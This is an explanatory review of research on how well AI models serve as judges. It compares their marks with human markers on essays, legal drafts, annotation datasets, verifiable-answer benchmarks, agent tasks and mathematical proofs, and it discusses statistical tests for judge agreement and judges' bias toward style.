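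Judges can have low error and still disagree with people about which essays are better, as a test with marked sample essays shows. Without guidance, the judges were harsh, giving an average mark of 52.4, compared with 66.3 from people. The marking guide that the human markers had used raised the judges' average only to 53.6. The researchers then added five scripts to the prompt along with the marks people had given them, from near the bottom of the range to near the top. The judges' average rose to 64.0, and the error of the five models' combined mark fell to 3.2 marks, from 13.4 without guidance. However, the individual models' rank correlations with the human marks stayed between −0.02 and 0.11.

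The error of 3.2 marks is measured from the average of five people's marks, which is much steadier than any one person's mark. It therefore doesn't show that the judges were better than human markers, even though two people differed by 6.8 marks on average. The spread of the human marks suggests that a marker who gave every script 66 without reading it would have had an error of about 2.4, slightly better than the judges with sample essays.

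The plots, which students and AI models drew for a laboratory course, are at the other extreme. People scored each one from 0 to 5 for things like correct science and sensible axes, units and labels. Only GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini judged them, because the other two models could not read images. All three ranked the plots in nearly the same order as people did, but their marks were not all as close. On a submission's total out of 70, pairs of people differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks. Gemini's average error of 4.2 is within that range, but Claude's 6.6 and GPT-5.2's 7.1 are above it.

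Yeadon and colleagues attribute the contrast to the task. A plot has specific features that a marker can point to, while an essay needs an overall judgment about argument and style. That is plausible, but the plots also varied more in quality. Their human marks had a standard deviation of 21.8 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the essays. Much of that spread came from mixing AI and student work, since human markers gave the AI submissions an average of 40.7 out of 70 and the students' 64.3. Ranking work is easier when some of it is plainly bad. The models also saw the notebook that led up to each plot, which the human markers did not have in the same form. A fairer comparison would need essays that varied as much in quality as the plots did.

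### Does a judge behave like one more rater?

Han and colleagues tested AI judges on a task where people agree well. They collected 1,994 questions with known answers from six datasets, including company documents and technical support, and had older models such as Llama 3.1 answer them. Three trained annotators compared each response with the correct answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Their average kappa with one another was 0.801. The 54 AI judges scored each response twice, with the order of the response and the correct answer reversed the second time, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

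To see whether a judge could pass for one of the annotators, the researchers put it in a group with the three people, calculated kappa for every pair, and then computed

z = (judge's average kappa − human average kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

A z between −1 and 1 means the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Of the 27 judges that passed both this test and the correlation threshold, 23 fell in this range. The other four scored above 1, which the researchers call "super-consistent". The highest was Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, with a kappa of 0.813.

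Han and colleagues say that super-consistency could mean that a judge is more reliable or that it oversimplifies hard cases. Another, more ordinary explanation, which also applied to GPT-4 on MT-Bench, is that a judge can beat the human average just by siding with the majority.

The boundary between the groups also depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. The published scores imply a human average near 0.78 in this part of the test and a standard deviation of about 0.024, so a judge counts as human-like if its kappa is roughly between 0.76 and 0.80. With the conventional z range of −1.96 to 1.96, 33 judges would have counted as human-like instead of 27.

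The broader result is more reliable than the labels. When models are given the correct answer and only have to judge whether a response matches it, many agree with trained people about as well as those people agree with each other. The model doesn't have to be recent. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.880), while the newer GPT-5-chat had 0.809.

### Lawyers comparing legal work

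Professional work rarely has one correct answer, so benchmarks for it use rubrics or direct comparisons. OpenAI's HealthBench grades medical answers with rubrics, while GDPval compares pieces of work with each other on tasks from several professions, including law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same legal tasks, first with lawyers and then with AI judges.

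The researchers took 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers that differed in qualities such as depth of analysis and precision, so they could check whether graders recovered the intended order. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level using a rubric written by legal experts, or compared the three answers in pairs.

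The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. For a human baseline, the researchers compared each lawyer's choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers on the same task and pair of levels. The two matched 66.2% of the time, with a plausible range of 61.8 to 70.7%. The lawyers usually saw different answers from the same level, so agreement would probably be higher if they had all judged identical texts.

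Pooling many uncertain verdicts gave a much clearer result. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, and the order from their pooled comparisons correlated at 0.908 with the intended order. Rubric scores pooled in the same way correlated at only 0.150. Rubric scoring also took longer, a median of 4.7 minutes per answer, against 1.9 minutes per comparison.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 grade the same work. For each task, they compared its ordering of the three levels with the lawyers' ordering:

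| | Correlation with lawyers, rubrics | Correlation with lawyers, comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.200 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.242 | 0.611 |

The low correlations for rubrics reveal little about the judges because the human scores, as with the Durham essays, barely reflected the intended order. Human comparisons did produce a clear order, and GPT-5.4 often departed from it. One likely reason is that pooling judgments helps people more than it helps a single model. Different lawyers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but a model that prefers the wrong level on a task may do so every time.

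The smaller model's lead over GPT-5.4 is uncertain. Each task has only three levels to order, with no ties, so its correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The average over 30 tasks therefore has a margin of error of up to about 0.25, which is roughly the gap between the two models.

The lawyers' preferences may partly reflect length, because better answers tended to be longer. To test this, Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-quality answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, then collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since a thorough legal analysis has more to cover. But a judge that matched these lawyers perfectly would also share any bias they had towards length.

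### The alternative annotator test

All these studies leave the reader to decide whether the judge's figure is close enough to the human one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn that decision into a statistical test. It needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled. The procedure has four steps:

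1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, see how well the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the missing annotator's label matches them.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the missing annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. A draw counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work.
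4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

For example, three people might label an item A, A and B, while the judge labels it A. If the third person is left out, the judge matches both remaining labels and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins. If the first person is left out, the remaining labels are A and B, so the judge and the first person each match one and draw.

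The size of the allowance can decide whether the judge wins. Suppose that over 100 items the judge is closer to the remaining annotators on 15, the missing annotator is closer on 20, and 65 are draws. Draws count for both, so the judge's share is 80% and the annotator's is 85%, which puts the judge 5 points behind. With an allowance of 20 points, the test rules out a shortfall of 20 points or more (p is about 0.007), so the judge wins. With an allowance of 10 points, the same data give a p of about 0.2, and the judge doesn't win.

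Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. This makes sense for a budget, but it means a judge can qualify to replace a doctor more easily than to replace a crowd worker. A smaller allowance suits someone who cares more about accuracy than cost.

The test covered ten datasets and six models from 2024, including GPT-4o. With plain instructions, none of the models passed on expert comparisons from MT-Bench, but on most of the other datasets at least one did. A single result for a dataset can also hide differences between its questions. On images of skin lesions, every judge that could read images passed on questions about colour, such as whether a lesion had a bluish glow, but the judges struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

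### A newer version and stronger judges

The original test works best when the same people label every item, which is rare in large projects. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet this condition, and designed a version that doesn't require knowing who gave which label.

Their version measures how agreement within a panel of people changes when a judge replaces one of them. A program draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the judge's label and calculates alpha again. It repeats this hundreds of times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than 10% of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha).

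On SummEval, the set of graded summaries, the human alpha was 0.60, so the permitted loss was 0.04. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lowered alpha to 0.54 and failed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, so people agreed better with the judge than with each other.

The researchers tested 18 judges on 20 datasets. Some judges could not handle every type of data, which left 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With instructions to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of them (35%). When each judge could use whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several methods on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method, and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of the 17 it could attempt.

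The dataset mattered more than the choice of model. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, though the size of the failures varied widely. On Flickr8k, where people rate how well captions fit photographs, the human alpha was 0.87 and the permitted loss was only 0.013. The best judge narrowly failed, bringing alpha down to 0.85. On a dataset called Loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but the best judge brought it down to 0.61. Since replacing one of three people affects two of the three pairs, that judge's agreement with individual people must have been only about 0.47. A judge can therefore do poorly even when strong human agreement shows that a task has a clear answer.

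Omar and colleagues checked the test against the truth on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, which contains small pictures whose contents are known. Human annotators identify them correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of judge and prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means little when people hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a judge that labelled items at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was 0.12 or lower in five of their own datasets, mostly those recording preferences between generated images, videos or voices. Agreement on the Durham essay marks would also be well below 0.2, so passing the test there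 would not show whether a model can mark essays.

Both versions of the test reward a judge for being close to what the annotators have in common. If most annotators make the same mistake, a judge that also makes it will do better than one that doesn't. If the annotators come from two groups with different views, a judge that follows the larger group usually passes, even if it never agrees with the smaller one.

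### Items with more than one defensible label

Some disagreement between people comes from error or taste, and some arises because one person would accept two labels for the same item. A sarcastic comment may be toxic if read as an attack and harmless if read as a joke between friends, and the instructions may not specify which reading to use. Most studies still require a single label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this requirement can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge.

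In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 40 are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless and 30 could be either. When forced to choose, people call the 30 unclear comments harmless. Judge X finds the same 30 unclear, but calls them toxic when it has to choose. Judge Y calls them harmless, as people do, but also misses 15 of the clearly toxic ones. Judge Y agrees with people on 85 comments and judge X on only 70, but X is better for a website that wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, because it would flag all 70 such comments, while Y would flag only 25.

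Collecting more forced-choice labels doesn't show why people disagree. If half the people choose "toxic" and half choose "harmless", they may be split into two camps that are each sure of their answer, or they may all think both labels fit and be choosing at random. The forced choices look the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which labels people find acceptable unless the instructions specify how to handle unclear items.

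Their alternative is to ask each rater for every label that could reasonably apply. This gives the share of raters who would accept each label for each item, which can be compared with the same shares for the judge. The judge's users then decide how to treat unclear items. A content filter might remove a comment if 30% of raters would accept "toxic", while a study of how common abuse is might require a higher share.

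The researchers compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models from 2024 or earlier. On online comments labelled for toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by the usual method, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When all acceptable labels counted, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's.

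That 30% depends on an assumption about which other labels people would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only their forced choices. The researchers simulated the missing answers by varying the chance that someone who chose the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They treated the range they had measured in the AI judges as realistic. The judges differed widely, and on one task about the fluency of summaries, the chance ranged from 0.10 for one judge to 0.53 for another. Where the simulated chance for people was below about 0.2, a forced-choice measure that compared the full spread of labels worked nearly as well as the new method for choosing judges. The harm from forced choices was larger where many items were unclear. A study would have to measure how often real people would accept a second label on its own task.

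The easiest remedy is to add a third option, such as "maybe", and tell people to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. A team that already has forced-choice labels can ask people to label a small set of items both ways, then use the results to estimate what the other labels would have been. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as having every acceptable label for the whole dataset.

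## When a program can check the answer, how often is the judge right?

If a program can check the answer to a question, a judge's verdict is either right or wrong, with no need to average human opinions. *JudgeBench* tests judges on hard questions from public datasets that supply both the correct answers and a program to check responses. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the program checked every response. *JudgeBench* dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, then paired a correct response with an incorrect one for each remaining question. The final set has 154 pairs on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning (such as logic puzzles), 56 on competition maths and 42 on coding.

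One test question is to find how much information a noisy channel can carry, given a limit on its output power. Both responses use the same formula. One gets 0.5 bits, which is correct. The other gets 0.7925 bits because it treats the output power as signal power alone, when it also includes noise. A judge has to notice that mistake, because the responses differ in little else.

Using a single model to write both responses in a pair keeps their style roughly constant. If the correct response came from a strong model and the incorrect one from a weak model, a judge could often choose correctly by recognising the strong model's layout or tone. Judges also tend to favour responses from their own model, which can't affect the choice here. Length doesn't identify the correct response either. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that the correct response was the longer one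 in half of the pairs whose responses clearly differed in length.

The drawback is that the pairs are unusually hard for the model that wrote them. When the researchers built a second set from responses by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The accuracy of four other judges fell by between 1 and 7 points.

### From about 50% to above 90%

In 2024, GPT-4o chose correctly on 50.9% of the pairs with a plain prompt, and on 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. These are poor results, but they are better than random guessing, to which the paper compares them. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it changes its choice. A judge that guessed afresh each time would therefore pick the correct response twice on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first response would score zero.

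Two 2026 studies counted one verdict per pair. The April figures below come from the study of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues, and the September figures come from Li and colleagues.

| Judge | 2024–25, both orders | April 2026, one order | September 2026, one order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 66.7% | – |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 75.1% | 71.7% |
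| GPT-5.4 | – | 81.2% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 95.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 93.1% |

GPT-4o's two scores help to separate better judging from easier scoring. Easier scoring would roughly account for the ten-point rise if GPT-4o changed its choice with the order of the answers on about a fifth of the pairs, because half of those pairs count as correct when only one order is scored. The prompts also differed, which may explain some of the rise. The rest of the improvement, from 66.7% to over 95%, is between models that Norman and colleagues tested in the same way.

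The top two accuracy scores, for Gemini and Claude, are probably a little high. With two equally common labels, kappa should equal twice the accuracy minus 1, which is 0.93 for Gemini, but its published kappa is 0.841. The two values probably differ because the accuracy figure leaves out pairs on which the judge called a tie or gave no verdict. Counting those pairs as errors would put Gemini's accuracy at about 92% and that of Claude, whose kappa is 0.875, at about 94%.

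A judge's score can depend as much on the set-up as on the model. GPT-5.4 scored ten points higher in the September study than in the April one, while Gemini scored nine points lower. A score near 93% on 350 pairs has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the order of the best judges is uncertain.

A judge's agreement with human preferences is a poor guide to how well it picks verifiably correct answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, but came 20th on JudgeBench, where it chose the correct answer in 66.4% of pairs. The judges also differed much more on JudgeBench, where their kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, than on MT-Bench, where they ranged from 0.38 to 0.51.

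### What the higher scores show

Newer models may do better mainly because they can solve the questions. A judge that works out the answer for itself only has to see which response matches. The researchers behind *JudgeBench* looked into this by having four models answer the questions as well as judge the pairs:

| Model | Answered correctly | Judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
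| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o was bound to score somewhere in the middle because the researchers kept only questions that it sometimes got wrong. The questions weren't selected this way for the other three models, and each model's two scores are also close.

Solving and judging ability match less closely within subjects. All four models were better at judging maths than at doing it, perhaps because a wrong step is easier to spot than to avoid. On coding, all four scored at least 14 points lower as judges. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. There are only 42 coding pairs, and the rule about both orders makes it harder to score well at judging, but the gap is large enough that the ability to write a program probably doesn't guarantee the ability to spot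 a faulty one.

Judges are right more often when they have more time to reason. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 70.6% of pairs correctly at its lowest effort setting, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at the highest. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities without writing any text. Both scored 92.5% on the ordinary preference pairs of RewardBench, but on JudgeBench GPT-6 scored 93.1% and JEV 78.6%. A member of the team, who could not see the labels or the judges' verdicts, then examined the 69 pairs on which the two disagreed. That person sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and could not decide on 11, so errors in the labels don't explain the gap.

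These scores may not apply to judges' current work, because a 2024 model made the mistakes in these pairs. A developer in late 2026 usually wants to grade a current model, whose mistakes may be harder to find. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic grading, describes one grader that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger.

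Leaked test items could also explain part of the rise. The pairs and their labels are public, so models trained since 2024 may have seen them. Memorisation can't explain the whole rise, since o3-mini improved by ten points with more reasoning and no extra training, but it could still add several points to a newer model's score. Gupta and Joshi describe a test for leaks in which a model is given the first 60% of a problem and has to reproduce the rest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B could do this for 54.6% of MATH-500, a public set of maths problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. Running the same test on JudgeBench's questions would show which judges' scores to distrust. New pairs, made in the same way from new questions and a current model's responses, would be better still.

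### Code and software agents

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 judges on three coding tasks: writing code, repairing it and writing unit tests. All the judges were unstable. Their verdicts could change with the order of the responses, the names of variables or a misleading comment, none of which affects whether the code works. Small models that reason before answering, such as Qwen3-8B, could beat non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters. The earlier preprint, *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), describes 5,352 pairs and reports much lower accuracy on them than on coding pairs from previous benchmarks. Its judges date from mid-2025 or before, so current ones may be more stable.

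Software agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other programs, for example by clicking and typing. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks for agents in 33 desktop applications. Each application has a verifier that reads its internal state, such as the contents of a spreadsheet's cells. On 120 finished attempts, the verifiers reached the same verdict as human annotators 113 times (94%), and an AI judge did so 95 times (79%).

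The judge worked from screenshots and a log of the agent's actions. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot looks almost right, but a program that reads the cells will find the mistake. The gap between the two methods was smaller on individual requirements, where the verifiers agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. A task has about seven requirements on average and counts as complete only if the agent meets them all, so a few errors per hundred requirements can lead to many more wrong verdicts per hundred tasks.

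An earlier version of the verifiers agreed with people on only 85.2% of the same tasks, not much better than the judge. To find the faults, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simpler tasks and compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of an AI evaluator. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The verifier was at fault in 76 of these, and an automatic repair process fixed 68 of them. The AI evaluator thus helped find bugs in the programs, even though the finished programs were more accurate than the AI judge. The comparison covers only tasks that suit a program. The researchers left 17 others out of the benchmark because code could not reliably check every requirement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right boxes.

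An AI judge and a program can agree almost perfectly when a task ends in a short, unambiguous answer. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) had agents look things up and shop on imitation websites. One task was to say how many sound bars cost less than $150. GPT-5.1 judged each run using the reference answer, and the verification programs agreed with it 99.87% of the time. But GPT-5.1 marked only 11 of the 768 runs as failures, so a program that passed every run would have agreed with it 98.57% of the time. Eleven failures are too few to show how often either method accepts a wrong answer. A separate check is more informative because it involved people, who agreed with the judge on 98.5% of 200 randomly chosen runs.

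A judge did far worse in Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, which tested whether a flight-booking assistant followed its operator's rules. Programs checked most of the rules. An AI judge helped to check four that seemed to need interpretation, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers later labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed on only one. On the other 207, the results were:

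| | People: violation | People: no violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge reported a violation in 159 cases (77%), while people reported one in 42 (20%). People agreed with 38 of the judge's 159 reports, a precision of 24%, so about three in four were false alarms. The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations that people reported, a recall of 90%. Raw agreement was 39.6%, but a judge that never reported a violation would have reached 79.7%. Balanced accuracy was 58.6%, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

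Precision was 65% for the rule about mentioning premium options but 0% for the rule about confirmation. The confirmation rule applies only when the assistant makes or changes a booking, which it almost never did, and a program can check that from the log of its actions. Repeated calls to the judge had given the same label more than 90% of the time, so a consistency test would not have exposed the problem.

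The false alarms had little effect on the main result. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with programs, the share of rules that their best method had caught the assistant breaking fell from 60% to 55%. A rule counts towards that share if the assistant breaks it at least once, so most of the false alarms made no difference. They would have mattered much more to a company that wanted to know how often its assistant broke the rules, or that had to investigate every report.

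### When the program is wrong

Programs that match answers against a key also make mistakes, and may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based matchers accept a maths answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but that on average they accept only 86 to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of right answers. Settings make a large difference. Four configurations of widely used maths matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key.

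Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, but the program checking its answers rejects one in ten of the correct ones. The program would score the model at 72%, and a perfect judge would agree with the program only 92% of the time. Anyone who trusted the program would count the other 8% as the judge's errors. *JudgeBench* had this problem when its programs rejected correct responses over small differences in format. It also used GPT-4o-mini to check the responses and dropped those on which GPT-4o-mini and the program disagreed.

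Replacing the matcher with an AI judge can lead to more errors. On MATH-500, one rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The best current judges may do better. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the existing labels on 145 of 150 replies to multiple-choice questions, though matching a letter is easier than matching a formula.

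Unit tests more often err by passing faulty code. When researchers gave HumanEval, a popular set of short programming exercises, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 19 to 29%, according to Gupta and Joshi. On a similar set called MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer list of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer list also rejected some correct programs. Having a language model write the missing tests is risky too. In one study, 61.9% of such tests rejected the correct solution.

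Even a complete set of tests checks only what the code does when it runs. A patch can pass them all and still duplicate an existing function or be too tangled for anyone else to maintain, and either flaw would give a maintainer good reason to reject it.

### Mathematical proofs

A correct final answer doesn't show that the argument behind it is correct, since a student or a model can guess or make two mistakes that cancel out. Many advanced questions ask for a proof and have no final answer to match. In both cases someone has to read the argument, and doing that well takes a lot of expert time. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking proofs. Where possible, two of them marked each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements.

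Mathematicians agree much more often on whether a proof passes than on its exact mark. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites agreement of about 90.4% for pass-or-fail marking in competitions. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts gave the same mark to 32.3% of 65 answers.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared AI judges' assessments with human marks on 200 proofs in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the proof. A proof passed if it earned at least 6 of the 7 marks.

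| Grader | Agreement on pass or fail | Kappa | Cost of 200 proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 84.0% | 0.65 | $28.61 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

These judges come within about six points of the human figure of 90.4%, although that figure comes from other proofs. Their order in the table means little, because each score has a margin of error of about 5 points. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs and DeepSeek 88.1%. Two cheap models did as well as two that cost 40 to 100 times as much. This may be because the judges had a reference solution and so had less of the mathematics to work out themselves. Grayzel points to work by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without reference solutions were about 10% less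 accurate than the leading models. The expensive judges were better, however, at ranking the proofs by quality.

A judge that agrees with people about 85% of the time still passes many bad proofs. On the benchmark's full set of 1,000 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B passed 89% of the proofs that people had passed, but people had failed 28% of the proofs it passed. Grayzel tried a stricter rule that passed a proof only if GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma-4-31B all accepted it. This cut the share of bad proofs among the passes to 14.5%, but only 78% of the good proofs passed.

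AI judges can also be too harsh. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared an AI grader with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups agreed on the quality of a solution 86.7% of the time, but they agreed with the AI only 67.3% and 62.7% of the time. When the assistants disagreed among themselves, one had often missed an error, but when they disagreed with the AI, it had often found a real error and treated it as more serious than they did. The AI also required students to spell out more of their reasoning, and it sometimes took marks off for an approach that differed from the instructor's. The evaluators for *QEDBENCH* had explicit instructions to give full marks to any complete proof, whatever its approach, and an AI judge may need the same instruction.

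Results on graduate-level graph theory are less encouraging. In *GTBench* (2026), kappa between the AI judge and two human experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The judge and the experts gave GPT-5 almost the same overall score, 82% and 81%, but their scores were further apart for every other model. On one topic, the experts mostly found made-up claims where the judge reported a wrong method. *GTBench* suggests that the judge has trouble noticing subtle errors in definitions when a proof is long.

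Formal proof checking removes the need to judge the argument. The theorem and its proof must be written in a precise language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, however clumsy it looks. The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, a translation might accidentally assume a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof of whatever the statement claims.

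Mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. The findings included empty statements like the one above, which inflate a model's score, and unprovable statements, which lower it. Automatic translation also introduces errors. One system that translated answers into Lean before proving them reached a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but that usually means reading a few lines and the definitions they use instead of the whole proof.

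## Why do judges reward style over substance?

An AI judge has to mark essays and research proposals by reading them, because they can't be run like a program or checked in Lean. It may reward good writing even when the content is weak or wrong. OpRaise, a project led by psychologists at the University of Cambridge, recently tested this on real student work.

### 761 psychology essays

The OpRaise team collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for their degrees between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 133 came from Cambridge, 172 from the University of Nottingham and 456 from Manchester Metropolitan University. Examiners had already marked each essay out of 100, and the team had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them too. For each model, the team tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the essays, then tested the prompt with the smallest error on the other 608. *AI in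 University Assessment* (OpRaise, May 2026) summarises the results, and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026) gives the full analysis.

British universities group marks into bands. A First is 70 or above, an upper second is 60 to 69 and a lower second is 50 to 59, with Thirds and fails below that. The weighted average of the models' marks fell in the same band as the examiners' mark for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Met essays.

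A marker that gave every essay an upper second without reading it would match the examiners on 53% of the Cambridge essays and 36% of the Manchester Met ones, which is slightly better than the models did at Manchester Met. The models' marks did partly reflect quality, because their rank correlation with the examiners' marks was 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Met. Earlier studies of psychology marking in Britain found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between two human markers. Each OpRaise essay has only one official mark, so we don't know how closely a second examiner would have agreed.

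The models' marks bunched around 61. On average they gave 11.6 marks too many to essays that examiners had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to Firsts. A ten-mark gap between two essays in the examiners' marks shrank to about three in the models' marks.

Some of this would happen with any imperfect marker. Suppose two examiners both average 63, use the same range of marks and correlate at 0.5. An essay that the first examiner gives 75 will get about 63 + 0.5 × 12 = 69 from the second, because some top marks are partly luck. But the models' marks were also less spread out than the examiners', with a spread 46% to 83% as wide. Choosing prompts for low error may have encouraged this, since marks near the middle keep the error low. Explicitly telling the models to stop bunching their marks improved none of them.

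The models' average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, and in the later analysis Corsi and colleagues calculate that the mix of grades accounts for only 0.4 marks of that gap. This mostly rules out an earlier explanation. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published with the May report, attributed the differences between universities to the range of grades, which was widest at Manchester Met. The rest of the gap might come from the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent examiners.

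A model's disagreement with one examiner can look less serious when a second examiner has marked the same work. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) used English essays, each marked by two examiners, from the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The models agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other, though the test had only eight questions.

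The OpRaise models also agreed with each other more than with the examiners. Weighted kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models, but between 0.33 and 0.61 for the combined mark and the examiners. All three models missed the official mark in the same direction on 63.4% of essays, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. This explains why averaging the models didn't reliably beat the best single one. The models weren't necessarily wrong each time they all differed from an examiner, since a generous examiner would make all three look harsh.

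### What the link with language can prove

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay, such as word count, range of vocabulary and sentence structure. The combined AI mark correlated reliably with 20 of them, while the examiners' marks correlated reliably with five. According to OpRaise, AI marks rose with length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and the use of words that connect ideas. These effects were small in the AI marks and mostly negligible in the human marks.

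Surface features predict the AI marks better than they predict the human marks, but this doesn't show that the features caused the marks. A student who has read more may write a longer essay with a wider vocabulary and also make a better argument. A model that rewarded only the argument would still tend to give that essay a higher mark.

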